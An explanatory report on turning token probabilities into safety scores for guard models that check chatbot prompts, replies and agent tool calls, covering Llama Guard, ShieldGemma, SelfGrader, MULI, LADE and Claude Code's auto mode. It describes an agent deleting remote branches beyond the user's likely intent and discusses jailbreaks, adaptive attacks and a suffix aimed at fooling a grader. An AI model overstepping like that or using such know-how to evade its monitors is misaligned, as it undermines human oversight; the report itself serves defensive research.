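# Token probabilities as a safety signal: classifiers that check model outputs and agent actions from logits

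## What token probabilities are and how they can serve as a safety check

A large language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before writing each one, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software running the model picks one token and normally discards the other probabilities. Developers can instead keep them and turn them into a safety score that rises with the chance that a chatbot's reply or an AI agent's next action breaks a set of rules.

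Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for example, works through tool calls, which are requests to run a shell command, fetch a web page or use some other program. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident in which a user asked the agent to clean up old branches. The agent listed the branches on the remote server, built a pattern to match them and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the local copies. Software can still block a call like this after the agent proposes it and before it runs.

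People used to click "approve" before an agent's action ran. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests, which suggests that many click without reading. In auto mode, which became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14, 2026, a second model checks the riskier tool calls. It receives the user's messages and the tool calls, without the agent's explanations, and outputs one token, "yes" to block or "no" to allow. After a "yes", the model reviews the same material again, this time writing out its reasoning, and this slower pass determines whether the call is blocked.

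Anthropic describes the output of the fast pass as a word, but the model computes a probability for "yes" and another for "no" before it produces either. A "yes" at 51% is much weaker grounds for blocking than a "yes" at 99%. An operator who reads the probability can tell these cases apart and choose how high it must be to block.

In this report, the policy is the written set of rules that a check applies. Anthropic's default policy has more than twenty block rules, which users can edit. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* includes a chat policy under which asking for pipe-bomb instructions is a violation but asking about history's deadliest terrorist attacks is not. The reply model is the model whose replies or actions are being checked. A guard model is a language model used as a judge, either one trained for that job or a general model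 given suitable instructions.

### From logits to probabilities

The model's raw output is a list of logits, one number per vocabulary token, and a logit can be any number, positive or negative. *Prune 'n Predict* (2025), a paper on multiple-choice questions, sets out the mechanics: a prompt of n tokens yields n such lists, and only the last one concerns the token that comes next. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total:

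p(token) = exp(logit of that token) / sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

Suppose a vocabulary has just three tokens, and someone has asked the model whether a tool call is safe.

| Token | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "unsafe" | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.665 |
| "safe" | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.245 |
| "The" | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.090 |

Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to all three logits would not change the last column, and a token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is always 2.72 times as probable.

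The model might begin a sentence with "The" instead of giving a verdict. The usual remedy is to drop such tokens and rescale the probabilities of the label tokens, "safe" and "unsafe", which stand for the verdicts. The label-token score is then 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.731. The logit difference of 1 gives the same score, since 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) is also 0.731. Some papers report probabilities and others report the logit difference, but the two contain the same information.

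However, rescaling hides how likely the model was to give a verdict at all. If the logit of "The" rises from 0 to 6, the two label tokens together hold only 2.4% of the probability, yet the label-token score stays at 0.731. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) uses the rescaled score for the labels "U" and "S" but keeps the full-vocabulary probabilities as a control. It also confirms that each label is a single token in every model tested. This matters because a word that the tokenizer splits in two has no single logit to read.

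### Three sources of a score

The label-token score comes from giving a model the reply or proposed action, asking for a verdict, and reading the probabilities of the possible answers. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, applied this method to nine guard models, whose label pairs include "safe / unsafe", "harmful / unharmful" and "yes / no". Son (2026), in *Governed MCP*, applied it to agents, with a gate that compares the logits of "Safe" and "Dangerous" before a tool call runs. The method needs no further training of the judging model, but it does need extra computation, because a model must process the question and usually the whole text too.

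A safety check can also use the next-token distribution that the reply model already computes when it starts to answer a user, without asking a model a separate question. *Toxicity Detection for Free* (Hu, Piet et al., 2024) found that "Sorry" and "Cannot" tend to get higher logits at the first position of the reply after toxic prompts than after harmless ones. This difference can appear even when a refusal is the less likely outcome and the model goes on to comply. The paper's detector weighs the logits of the whole vocabulary, with weights learned from labelled prompts. It adds almost no computation, but it scores the user's prompt, before any reply or action exists.

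The remaining source is the model's hidden states, or activations, which are long vectors of numbers that the model computes for each token at each layer before it produces logits. An activation probe is a small classifier trained on those vectors. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest kind. It takes the vectors from one middle layer, multiplies each by a learned set of weights, averages the results over all tokens and converts the average to a number between 0 and 1. If that number exceeds a threshold, the system intervenes. The monitored model has already produced the activations, so the only extra computation is running the probe. This work at Google DeepMind informed the probes now used to detect misuse of Gemini for cyber-attacks. Probes require labelled examples and access to the model's internals, and an outside customer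 of a hosted model normally lacks that access.

Kramár and colleagues compare their probes with a prompted Gemini model that reads the text and writes out a verdict. This baseline returns only the decision, with no threshold to adjust. A label-token score also starts with a question to a language model, but it is a different method, and a result from comparing probes with one does not automatically apply to the other.

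The word "probe" has several meanings in this literature. Kramár and colleagues use it for a classifier on activations, while Son's "probe prompt" is the text given to the model before the gate reads its logits. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) uses it for a procedure that appends the sentence "Note that this is illegal and unethical" to a reply and measures the probability the model assigns to the last three words. Anthropic calls its screen for planted instructions in tool results a probe, but doesn't explain how the screen is built. Below, "activation probe" always means the classifier on hidden states, and "appended question" means text added to obtain a verdict.

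### Counting the errors

Take 100 tool calls, half of which break the policy, and a check that flags 35 of them.

| | Flagged | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Violates the policy (50) | 30 | 20 |
| Harmless (50) | 5 | 45 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that really are violations, here 30 of 35, or 86%. Recall, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of violations that the check catches: 30 of 50, or 60%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it wrongly flags, 5 of 50, or 10%. "Over-refusal rate" is another name for that last fraction, common where the harmless items resemble harmful ones on purpose. F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

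F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For this check it comes to 71%.

A rule that flags every call would have 100% recall, 50% precision and an F1 of 67%. That is four points below the first check, which lets 45 of the 50 harmless calls through, while the rule would stop the agent from doing anything. If the first check had caught 26 violations instead of 30, with the same five false alarms, its F1 would have been 64%, lower than the F1 of the rule that flags everything.

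A classifier that flags everything has an F1 of 2s / (1 + s), where s is the share of test items that are violations. Readers need this baseline to interpret any F1 in a paper, but papers do not always report it.

Published classifiers sometimes have a lower F1 than flagging everything would. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested several existing toxicity detectors on real chatbot prompts. One of them, HateBERT, had 77.3% recall but 6.3% precision, for an F1 of 11.6%. Flagging every prompt would have scored at least 13%, because toxic prompts make up 7.10% of the whole dataset and a larger share of the portion used for scoring. In the same test, OpenAI's moderation tool had 84.3% precision but 11.7% recall.

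Precision also depends on how common violations are in the traffic, even when the check stays the same. If only 70 of 1,000 calls are violations, the check from the table, at the same rates, catches 42 of them and raises 93 false alarms, so precision drops from 86% to 31%. Recall and the false-positive rate do not shift in this way, so they are better for judging how a check might behave in deployment. Anthropic reports its results for auto mode in roughly that form. The fast yes-or-no pass wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls and missed 6.6% of dangerous actions. Adding the slower pass reduced false positives to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The dangerous set held only 52 actions, so 17% is about nine cases.

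Unlike a bare verdict, a score allows many such trade-offs, one for each threshold. The area under the curve summarizes them. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves, and the area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless item. With violations at 0.9 and 0.4 and harmless items at 0.6 and 0.2, three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so the area is 0.75. An uninformative score gets 0.5. Some papers instead plot precision against recall and report the area under that curve (AUPRC). An uninformative score then gets roughly the share of violations in the data, about 0.07 on ToxicChat, so AUPRC figures from test sets with different shares of violations are not comparable. Both areas depend only on the order of the scores. Halving every score would change neither area, so neither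 measures calibration, which is whether, for example, about 80% of the cases scored 0.8 are violations.

Hu and colleagues argue that most of the curve is irrelevant because a provider whose users are nearly all harmless can tolerate very few false alarms, so they also report recall at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. This seems the right metric, but it is hard to estimate reliably. Their ToxicChat test data contain 4,721 harmless prompts, so the limit allows only four false alarms, and a few doubtful labels could shift the result.

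### The test sets

Four public datasets supply much of the evidence:

- ToxicChat, from Lin and colleagues, has 10,166 real user prompts from a public chatbot demo, most of them harmless.
- HarmBench, by Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, lists 510 harmful behaviours to request from a model, 400 in text and 110 involving images, with no harmless ones.
- XSTest, by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, pairs 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, with 200 that are unsafe.
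- WildGuardMix, by Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, has about 92,000 labelled items, harmful and harmless, plain and disguised; its test part holds 1,725 pairs of prompt and reply with human labels.

A model that refuses every prompt would be "perfectly harmless but also completely useless", as Röttger and colleagues put it. Yet a rule that flags everything gets an F1 of 100% on HarmBench, compared with 62% on XSTest and 13% on the test half of ToxicChat. A high block rate on HarmBench therefore shows that a check catches harmful requests, but not whether it also blocks harmless ones.

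Anthropic's comparison of auto mode with human testers has the same gap. In a study of 1,053 paid testers who each encountered one planted dangerous command, the testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and auto mode blocked 89%. A gate that blocked every command would have scored 100%, and the evidence that auto mode doesn't block everything comes from the separate, earlier measurement on ordinary traffic.

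Disagreement among human labelers limits what these scores can show. Three annotators judged each WildGuardMix test pair, and their agreement on whether a reply was harmful, corrected for chance, was 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A difference of a few F1 points between two checks may therefore reflect which annotators' judgment of borderline replies became the label. In addition, none of the four datasets consists of tool calls. Artificial Analysis, which tested a range of guard models on ToxicChat, XSTest and the WildGuardMix test prompts, lists tool calls among the things future tests still have to cover.

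## Asking for a verdict and reading the probability of the answer

The label-token score starts from a template, a fixed text with gaps for the policy and the material under review. For a coding agent, the filled-in text might contain a rule against deleting files that the user did not name, the user's request, the proposed command, and the question "Is this command safe or unsafe? Answer with one word." A guard model processes this text in one forward pass, a single run through its layers, and produces a logit for every token that could come next. The checking software takes the logits of "unsafe" and "safe" and converts them into two probabilities that sum to 1.

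Suppose the logit of "unsafe" is 12.1 and the logit of "safe" is 10.4. With u for the logit of "unsafe" and s for the logit of "safe", the score is

score = exp(u) / (exp(u) + exp(s))

Dividing the top and the bottom by exp(u) leaves

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u − s)))

This is the logistic function of the logit difference, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The difference here is 1.7, so exp(−1.7) is 0.183 and the score is 1 / 1.183, or about 0.85.

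A threshold t on the score is the same as a threshold of ln(t / (1 − t)) on the logit difference, so 0.5 corresponds to a difference of 0, 0.9 to about 2.2 and 0.99 to about 4.6. An operator would block the example command at a threshold of 0.5 but let it run at 0.9.

The score also ranks commands that would all get the same written verdict. The guard model's most probable word is "unsafe" for commands that score 0.55, 0.85 and 0.99, but a reviewer with time to check only one can choose the most likely violation. Reading the score also avoids the randomness of sampling. Software that samples the word according to its probability would get "safe" for the example command about 15% of the time.

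The method is fast because the guard model's score is ready after one forward pass, and generating text would take another pass for each further token. The drawback is that the verdict comes before any written reasoning, which is why Anthropic follows its fast pass with a slower one.

### Llama Guard and ShieldGemma

Meta and Google have both trained guard models to answer this kind of question. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B with a four-part template: a numbered list of forbidden categories, an instruction to judge either the user or the agent, the conversation, and the required output format. In one example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the agent answers, "Go to the zoo, steal one." The correct output is "safe" for the user's message and, for the agent's reply, "unsafe" followed by the code for criminal planning on a second line.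 Because the verdict always comes first, the probability of the first token serves as the score.

Inan and colleagues wanted the verdict to depend on the categories in the template, so that users could write their own policy. For some training examples, they therefore deleted every category that the text violated and changed the correct answer to "safe". A model that ignored the list and flagged all harmful content would get those examples wrong.

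*ShieldGemma* (2024), by a team at Google, describes guard models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, built on Gemma 2. Their template covers one type of harm at a time and asks whether the user's prompt, or the chatbot's response, violates the stated principle. It tells the model to start with "Yes" or "No" and then to reason step by step, but the score uses only the first token:

score = (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + α) / (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + exp(LL(No)/T) + 2α)

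LL is the log of a token's probability over the whole vocabulary. T is a temperature, and values above 1 make scores less extreme. Google's published results use T = 1 and α = 0, which turns the formula into the plain label-token score.

The plain rescaled score does not show how much probability the labels held in total. The constant α addresses this by pulling the score closer to 0.5 as that total shrinks. With α at 0.05, a plain score of 0.85 falls to 0.82 if "Yes" and "No" hold all the probability, but to 0.56 if they hold 2% of it.

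Fine-tuning on one-word answers should move most of the probability onto the labels, so the weakness probably matters more for a general model that is only prompted. An operator can also record the labels' total probability next to the score, with almost no overhead, and treat cases with a low total as unanswered.

To get one overall score, the Google team asks about each harm separately and takes the highest result. Each added harm requires another forward pass and creates another chance for a false alarm. If each of six checks wrongly flagged 2% of harmless texts, and the errors were independent, the combined check would wrongly flag about 11%.

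On Google's test set of chatbot replies, the three ShieldGemma models have an AUPRC between 0.80 and 0.82, compared with 0.75 for GPT-4. The GPT-4 figure is also a label-token score, which Google computed by sending its template to OpenAI's API and converting the log probability of the first token. The method therefore also works on a hosted model if the provider returns token probabilities. But the comparison favours ShieldGemma, because its training examples came from the same pipeline as the test set.

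ToxicChat is a more independent test, though it contains only prompts. ShieldGemma's AUPRC on it is 0.78 to 0.81, compared with 0.63 for the original Llama Guard. The F1 figures are harder to compare, because *ShieldGemma* reports F1 at the best threshold for each model that produces a score. WildGuard, a guard model by Han and colleagues (2024), produces only a verdict, so it has no threshold to tune. Its F1 on ToxicChat is still 0.708, above 0.704 for the 2-billion-parameter ShieldGemma and 0.694 for the 9-billion-parameter one. ShieldGemma will probably do somewhat worse than its published F1 for an operator who has to fix a threshold in advance.

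Mozilla.ai's documentation page *ShieldGemma* describes a ready-made version in which the operator writes the policy as free text and can change the threshold from its default of 0.5. In Mozilla.ai's own measurements, this version wrongly flagged 10.8% of the safe prompts in XSTest and 13.7% of those in OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that sound harmful. This version checks only prompts, although Google's models can also check replies.

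None of this makes 0.85 a reliable probability of a violation, and Liu and colleagues found that guard models tend to be overconfident.

### Choosing the label words

The score requires each label to be a single token. "Safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens in Llama 2's tokenizer, as Inan and colleagues point out. If a tokenizer split "unsafe" into "un" and "safe", the logit of "un" would also cover answers that begin with "unclear" or "unfortunately", and separating them would take another forward pass. Many vocabularies also have separate entries for words that differ only in capitalization or a leading space, such as "Yes", "yes" and " Yes". Software that looks up the wrong entry reads the logit of a token the model would rarely write at that point.

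The choice of label words can shift the score even when every label is a single token. A label's logit depends partly on the text under review and partly on how readily the model writes that word after any such question. A model that tends to answer "Yes" will score harmless texts too high if "Yes" means a violation, and violations too low if "Yes" means safe. Contextual calibration is meant to measure and remove this bias. Fine-tuning can also reduce it, since training links the labels to the correct verdicts. The ProbeLogits experiments on agent actions compare "Yes" and "No" with "Safe" and "Dangerous".

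### Scores for several policy categories

An operator may need to know which rule a reply breaks, for instance to send suicide risk cases to a crisis team and fraud cases to an investigator. Inan and colleagues score each category by running Llama Guard with only that category in the template. This is simple, but every category in the policy needs a separate run. The categories can also be hard to separate. In Google's tests, GPT-4 flagged 76% of the hate speech examples as harassment.

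Llama Guard can instead list all the violated categories in one answer, such as "unsafe" followed by "S1, S3". *Token-Level Marginalization for Multi-Label LLM Classifiers* (Praharaj and Kasundra, 2025) compares three ways of getting a probability for each category from such a list.

- The conditional probability is the probability of the category's token at the step where the model writes it, given everything before it.
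- The joint probability multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens up to and including that one.
- The marginal probability adds up the probabilities of all possible answers that contain the category.

Suppose a model writes "unsafe" with probability 0.9. It then lists S1 first with probability 0.7 or S3 first with probability 0.3. After S1 it adds S3 with probability 0.6, and after S3 it always stops. Its most probable answer is "unsafe, S1, S3". The conditional probability of S3 in that answer is 0.6, which leaves out the chance that the model would have answered "safe". The joint probability is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.38, which is low mainly because S3 comes second in the list. The marginal probability also counts the answers that list S3 first, so it is 0.38 + 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.65. Only the marginal probability measures how likely the model is to name S3 at all, which is what the operator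 wants to know.

There are too many possible answers to compute the sum exactly, so Praharaj and Kasundra's algorithm explores a tree of continuations. At each step it keeps only the most probable tokens, for example those that together hold 99% of the probability, and it drops any path whose probability falls below one in ten million. Llama Guard's tokenizer splits the label "S1" into two tokens, "S" and "1". For the conditional estimate, Praharaj and Kasundra use the probability of the last token as an approximation for the whole label.

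They tested the estimates on about 2,300 synthetic texts and on BeaverTails, an existing safety dataset. The table gives F1 and the area under the curve (AUC) for two of their three models. "Written list" means using the model's written answer without probabilities.

| Model | Estimate | F1, synthetic | AUC, synthetic | F1, BeaverTails | AUC, BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Written list | 0.701 | – | 0.418 | – |
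| Llama Guard 3 | Conditional | 0.701 | 0.777 | 0.418 | 0.640 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Joint | 0.700 | 0.777 | 0.419 | 0.640 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Marginal | 0.768 | 0.906 | 0.449 | 0.805 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Written list | 0.697 | – | 0.373 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Conditional | 0.704 | 0.876 | 0.376 | 0.677 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Joint | 0.626 | 0.874 | 0.401 | 0.678 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Marginal | 0.738 | 0.934 | 0.424 | 0.809 |

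The marginal estimate has the best F1 and AUC on both datasets for both models and for Llama Guard 2. The conditional estimate barely improves on the written list, probably because it records probabilities only for categories the model wrote and so cannot recover one the model almost included. Llama 3.1 8B, a general model with no special safety training, has a slightly higher AUC than Llama Guard 3 when both use the marginal estimate.

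Language models generated the synthetic texts, and Praharaj and Kasundra kept only those for which the judgments of at least two of three language models matched the intended labels. Each text was meant to break two or three rules, so the synthetic test measures how well a method identifies the violated categories but not how often it flags harmless text. Exploring many paths also takes extra computation, which Praharaj and Kasundra say may rule out real-time use. Their results table omits Inan and colleagues' simpler method of using one category per prompt, which would be the natural comparison.

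### Grading on a scale of numbers

*SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the two verdict words with numbers. It grades the user's prompt before the reply model answers, and does not grade replies or tool calls. By default the reply model also does the grading, so the operator needs no separate guard model.

In its simplest form, the template contains an instruction to grade the user's prompt for maliciousness from 0 (completely harmless) to 9 (actively dangerous). It lists ten kinds of harm and gives sample questions with their grades, such as 0 for "How can I bake a chocolate cake?" and 9 for a question about blackmailing a coworker. The user's prompt comes next, followed by "Score:". The software converts the logits of the ten digits to probabilities, keeps the two most probable digits, and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. The grade is the average of those two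 digits, weighted by probability. If 7 has 0.6 and 8 has 0.4, the grade is 7.4.

Another template asks for a benignness grade on the reversed scale, where 9 means completely safe. SelfGrader combines the two grades:

score = 0.5 × maliciousness + 0.5 × (9 − benignness)

It blocks the prompt if the score is above 4.5, which happens exactly when the maliciousness grade is higher than the benignness grade. For example, a question about how to kill a Python process might get 6 for maliciousness, because of the word "kill", and 8 for benignness. Its combined score would be 3.5, so it would pass, whereas using the maliciousness grade alone would have blocked it.

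Zhang and colleagues tested SelfGrader on 2,215 jailbreak prompts from six kinds of attack. Jailbreak prompts are harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safety training. They also tested it on 2,119 harmless prompts from four sets: everyday instructions, mathematics, coding and OR-Bench. An attack succeeds only if it passes the check and gets a harmful reply, so the success rate depends partly on how often the reply model refuses. The share of attacks that pass the check is a better measure of SelfGrader itself. All rates in the table are averages across the six kinds of attack or the four harmless sets.

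| Reply model | Number tokens | Attack success without check | Attack success with SelfGrader | Attacks that pass the check | Harmless prompts blocked | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 101 | 9.98% | 0.11% | 2.51% | 1.9% | 0.77 s |
| Vicuna 13B | 10 | 54.94% | 7.45% | 18.50% | 0.5% | 0.74 s |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 | 14.93% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.33 s |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100 | 0.11% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.25 s |

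The best results in the table use about a hundred numbers rather than ten digits. Vicuna is limited to ten because its tokenizer has single tokens only for 0 to 9. SelfGrader also does worst on Vicuna, where 55% of the jailbreaks collected from real users pass the check and 25% succeed. On Llama 3, it wrongly blocks 1.9% of harmless prompts on average but 6.3% of those in OR-Bench. The average is lower because the mathematics and coding sets produced no false alarms. In the same experiments, Llama Guard took 0.62 seconds per prompt and wrongly blocked 5.4% of OR-Bench, but it let 71% of the attacks through.

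Most of the improvement seems to come from the anchor examples. Without them, the share of attacks that pass on Llama 3 rises from 2.5% to 70%. The length of the scale has a smaller effect, with 11.1% of attacks passing at two number tokens, 6.0% at ten, 2.5% at 101 and 2.2% at 1,000. These differences are uncertain because the ten-token results include success rates of 0.5% on attacks with only 100 prompts each, which would mean half a prompt in a single run. The experiments also don't include a Yes/No check with the same anchor examples, so they don't show whether numbers work better than words.

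SelfGrader performs much worse with only one of its two templates. With only the maliciousness grade, it blocks 29% of harmless prompts on average, including 77% of the coding tasks. With only the benignness grade, it lets about 75% of attacks through. (The paper gives this average as 48.47%, but that is the sum of the six attack success rates.) The model and user prompts are the same in both cases, but the direction of the question and its anchor examples are reversed. This suggests that the framing of a single-question check can strongly bias it towards blocking or allowing.

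There are reasons to treat the best figures with caution. For Llama 3 with what appear to be the same settings, an earlier version of the paper reported that 12.95% of attacks passed and 1.32% succeeded, with the same false alarm rate. The later figures also depend on how many number tokens the software keeps. Keeping 20 lets through 1.3% of the jailbreaks collected from real users, but keeping 10 lets through 8.5% and keeping 40 lets through 7.9%. Zhang and colleagues chose 20 by comparing results on prompts that also count towards the headline figures, so new prompts may well give a worse result. The error-free results on both Qwen models, across more than 4,000 prompts, need independent replication.

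Attackers can also revise their prompts in response to feedback. Zhang and colleagues tested three attacks that do this on Llama 3. On average, 8.3% of the prompts got past SelfGrader and 2.7% succeeded, whereas 51.3% succeeded without a check. TAP, one of the three attacks, got 20% of its prompts past SelfGrader.

They also tried adding a suffix designed to make the grader answer "0", and none of those prompts passed. But "0" means harmless on the maliciousness scale and dangerous on the benignness scale, so a suffix that makes "0" more likely in both templates pushes the combined score in opposite directions. An attacker who knew the formula would try to lower the combined score instead.

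Changing the policy requires only new instructions and examples. When Zhang and colleagues added a rule against medical questions, with matching examples, the share of MedQA exam questions that SelfGrader blocked on Llama 3 rose from 0.4% to 94%. The false alarm rate on everyday instructions rose only from 1.36% to 1.40%.

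## Reading the reply model's own next-token distribution

The reply model's own distribution carries a signal because safety training teaches the model to refuse certain requests, and refusals tend to begin with the same few words. Suppose a user asks for a phishing email for a scene in a novel. The model might give "Sure" a probability of 0.90 as the first word of its reply and "Sorry" a probability of 0.03. It will usually write "Sure" and comply. But if "Sorry" has a probability of only 0.0001 after a question about baking bread, it is 300 times as likely after the phishing request.

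### Weighing the first token

Hu and colleagues first tested a version too slow for practical use. They took 100 toxic and 100 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, sampled 100 replies to each from Llama 2, and used the share of replies that opened with a refusal phrase as the score. With the best threshold, this score classified 80.5% of the prompts correctly, compared with 78% when they used a single reply per prompt.

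When the false-positive rate was limited to 1%, the score detected none of the toxic prompts. Llama 2 appears to have refused some harmless prompts in all 100 samples, which gave them the maximum score of 1.0. No threshold can separate these prompts from toxic prompts that also scored 1.0.

Logits have no such ceiling. Hu and colleagues used the logit of "Sorry" as the first token of the reply and got about the same accuracy, 81%, from one forward pass. At a 1% false-positive rate, it caught 9% of the toxic prompts. The logit of "I", which often opens a refusal such as "I cannot", caught 31%. These figures are rough because the test used 100 harmless prompts, so a 1% false-positive rate is a single false alarm.

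Their final detector is MULI, short for Moderation Using LLM Introspection. It uses every token in the vocabulary, more than 30,000 for Llama 2. It first converts each token's probability p to log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

On this scale, a rise from 0.0001 to 0.001 counts almost exactly as much as a rise from 0.001 to 0.01, so even a word the model will hardly ever write can affect the score. MULI then standardizes each token's log-odds using the mean and spread from the training prompts, multiplies each result by a learned weight, and adds up the products. The logistic function turns the sum into a score between 0 and 1.

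Sparse logistic regression is logistic regression trained to minimize the prediction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, a method called the lasso. It is called "sparse" because the penalty pushes most weights to zero. Without the penalty, MULI could memorize the training labels, because it has several times as many weights as training prompts (5,082 from ToxicChat).

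The table gives results on the ToxicChat test prompts. It compares a score from the reply model's own next-token distribution with Llama Guard's score, which is the logit difference between the label tokens "unsafe" and "safe".

| Check | AUPRC | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 0.1% | Recall at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MULI | 0.913 | 81.2% | 42.5% | 24.0% |
| Logit of "Cannot" alone | 0.540 | 34.0% | 8.3% | 5.5% |
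| Llama Guard | 0.701 | 49.7% | 5.2% | 1.4% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 0.631 | 39.0% | 6.1% | 2.8% |

At the 0.1% false-alarm limit, MULI catches 154 of the 362 toxic prompts and Llama Guard catches 19. The last column shows results with no false alarms among the 4,721 harmless prompts, so each figure in it depends on the one harmless prompt that scored highest.

MULI learned its weights from the training half of ToxicChat, while Llama Guard used its default instructions. The logit of "Cannot", which needs no training, does worse than Llama Guard on AUPRC and at the 1% limit, and only slightly better at the two strictest limits. Most of MULI's lead therefore comes from the learned weights. They may partly reflect the habits of ToxicChat's annotators, which would not carry over to another provider's traffic.

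Hu and colleagues ran a second test on prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations, which they labelled by hand and again split into training and test halves. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, MULI caught 66.9% of the toxic prompts, OpenAI's moderation tool 63.7% and Llama Guard 7.3%. At a 0.01% rate, the moderation tool caught more than MULI, 57.0% against 53.6%. Hu and colleagues say the moderation tool did well because these toxic prompts are easier to recognize. It gives a score above 0.5 to 71.5% of the toxic prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M but to only 14.9% of those in ToxicChat. If they are right, MULI helps most with ambiguous prompts and adds little when the toxicity is obvious.

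### Carrying the signal to another model

MULI's weights are tied to one model's vocabulary, so it must be retrained for each new reply model. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a detector called LADE that selects tokens on one model and reuses them on others. "Dark knowledge" is an older term for the information in an output distribution beyond its most probable token.

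The selection takes place on a reference model, Llama 3 8B. Lee and colleagues gave it 253 harmful requests from a benchmark called Hex-PHI and the safe prompts of XSTest, and recorded the first-token distribution for each. For every token they computed the gap between its two average probabilities:

gap = |mean probability after harmful requests − mean probability after harmless requests|

Suppose "I" has an average probability of 0.60 after harmful requests and 0.10 after harmless ones, while "Here" averages 0.02 and 0.25. The gaps are 0.50 and 0.23. LADE keeps the 500 tokens with the largest gaps, excluding special tokens and punctuation. Because the formula takes the absolute value, LADE also selects tokens that are more likely after harmless requests, like "Here".

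The software then has to find these tokens in the vocabulary of the model that LADE will protect. It turns each token into text, splits the text with the new tokenizer and keeps the first meaningful piece. About a fifth of the 500 tokens end up as the same piece as another token, as "danger" and "dangerous" can. One token in each such group keeps its full probability, and the software scales down the others according to how probable each was in the reference model after harmless requests. Lee and colleagues tested all 36 combinations of six models as reference and target. Average accuracy was 96.6% with the two steps for split and duplicate tokens and 89.3% without them.

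To check a request, LADE reads the 500 probabilities from the protected model, rescales them to sum to 1, and compares them with the probabilities the same model produced for known harmful requests. With three tokens instead of 500, a known harmful request might give 0.7 for "I", 0.2 for "Sorry" and 0.1 for "Here". A new request that gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 is at a distance of 0.14 from it, and a request for a bread recipe that gives 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 is at a distance of 0.93. LADE averages the distances to the five nearest harmful examples and blocks the request if the average is below a threshold. It sets the threshold so that about 90% of the harmful examples fall below it. It stores no harmless examples, because harmless requests are too varied to form a cluster.

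The method has no weights to train, but it depends on the safety training of the protected model. Average accuracy was 68.4% on Gemma 7B without instruction tuning, compared with 94.0% on the instruction-tuned version. On the untuned model, LADE flagged 94% of the requests in Hex-PHI, the benchmark that supplied its examples, but none of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench. This suggests that in an untuned model the distance mostly reflects how a request is phrased.

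Another experiment tested whether the signal is present even when the model does not refuse. Llama 3 had refused 234 of the 253 harmful requests used to select tokens. Lee and colleagues repeated the selection with only the 19 it had not refused, and rebuilt the harmful examples and the threshold to match. The new list contained 88% of the same tokens, and LADE's detection rates were unchanged, at 96.5% of harmful requests and 0.13% of harmless ones flagged. Nineteen requests is a small sample, but the result is hard to explain if the signal appears only when the model is about to refuse.

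The signal is also strongest at the first position. Accuracy was 96.6% with the first position alone, 92.2% with the second alone, and 84.5% with the third alone.

On Llama 3, LADE's average accuracy over ten test sets was 96.9%, ahead of WildGuard at 94.7% and Llama Guard 4 at 85.2%. Its lead over WildGuard comes entirely from 50 prompts written by PAIR, an attack in which one language model keeps rewording a request until another complies. LADE classified 78% of these correctly and WildGuard 55%. On the other nine sets, WildGuard averaged 99.1% and LADE 99.0%. LADE has a clearer advantage in speed, taking 34 milliseconds per request against 553 for WildGuard, and it needs no second model in memory.

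LADE's false alarm rate varies widely between reply models. The table shows the share of harmless requests it flagged in three sets close to sensitive subjects.

| Reply model | JailbreakBench, harmless part (100) | Cybersecurity (750) | Health (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.0% | 0% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 9.0% | 0% | 8.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 9.0% | 12.1% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2 7B | 22.0% | 8.8% | 13.7% |
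| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 10.1% | 12.8% |

An operator would have to repeat this measurement on the model in use, because a low rate on Llama is weak evidence of a low rate on Mistral. Accuracy is also sensitive to the threshold, peaking at 96.6% when 90% of the harmful examples fall inside it and dropping to about 94% when 88% or 93% do. These figures come from the same tests as the headline results, so accuracy on new data may well be lower.

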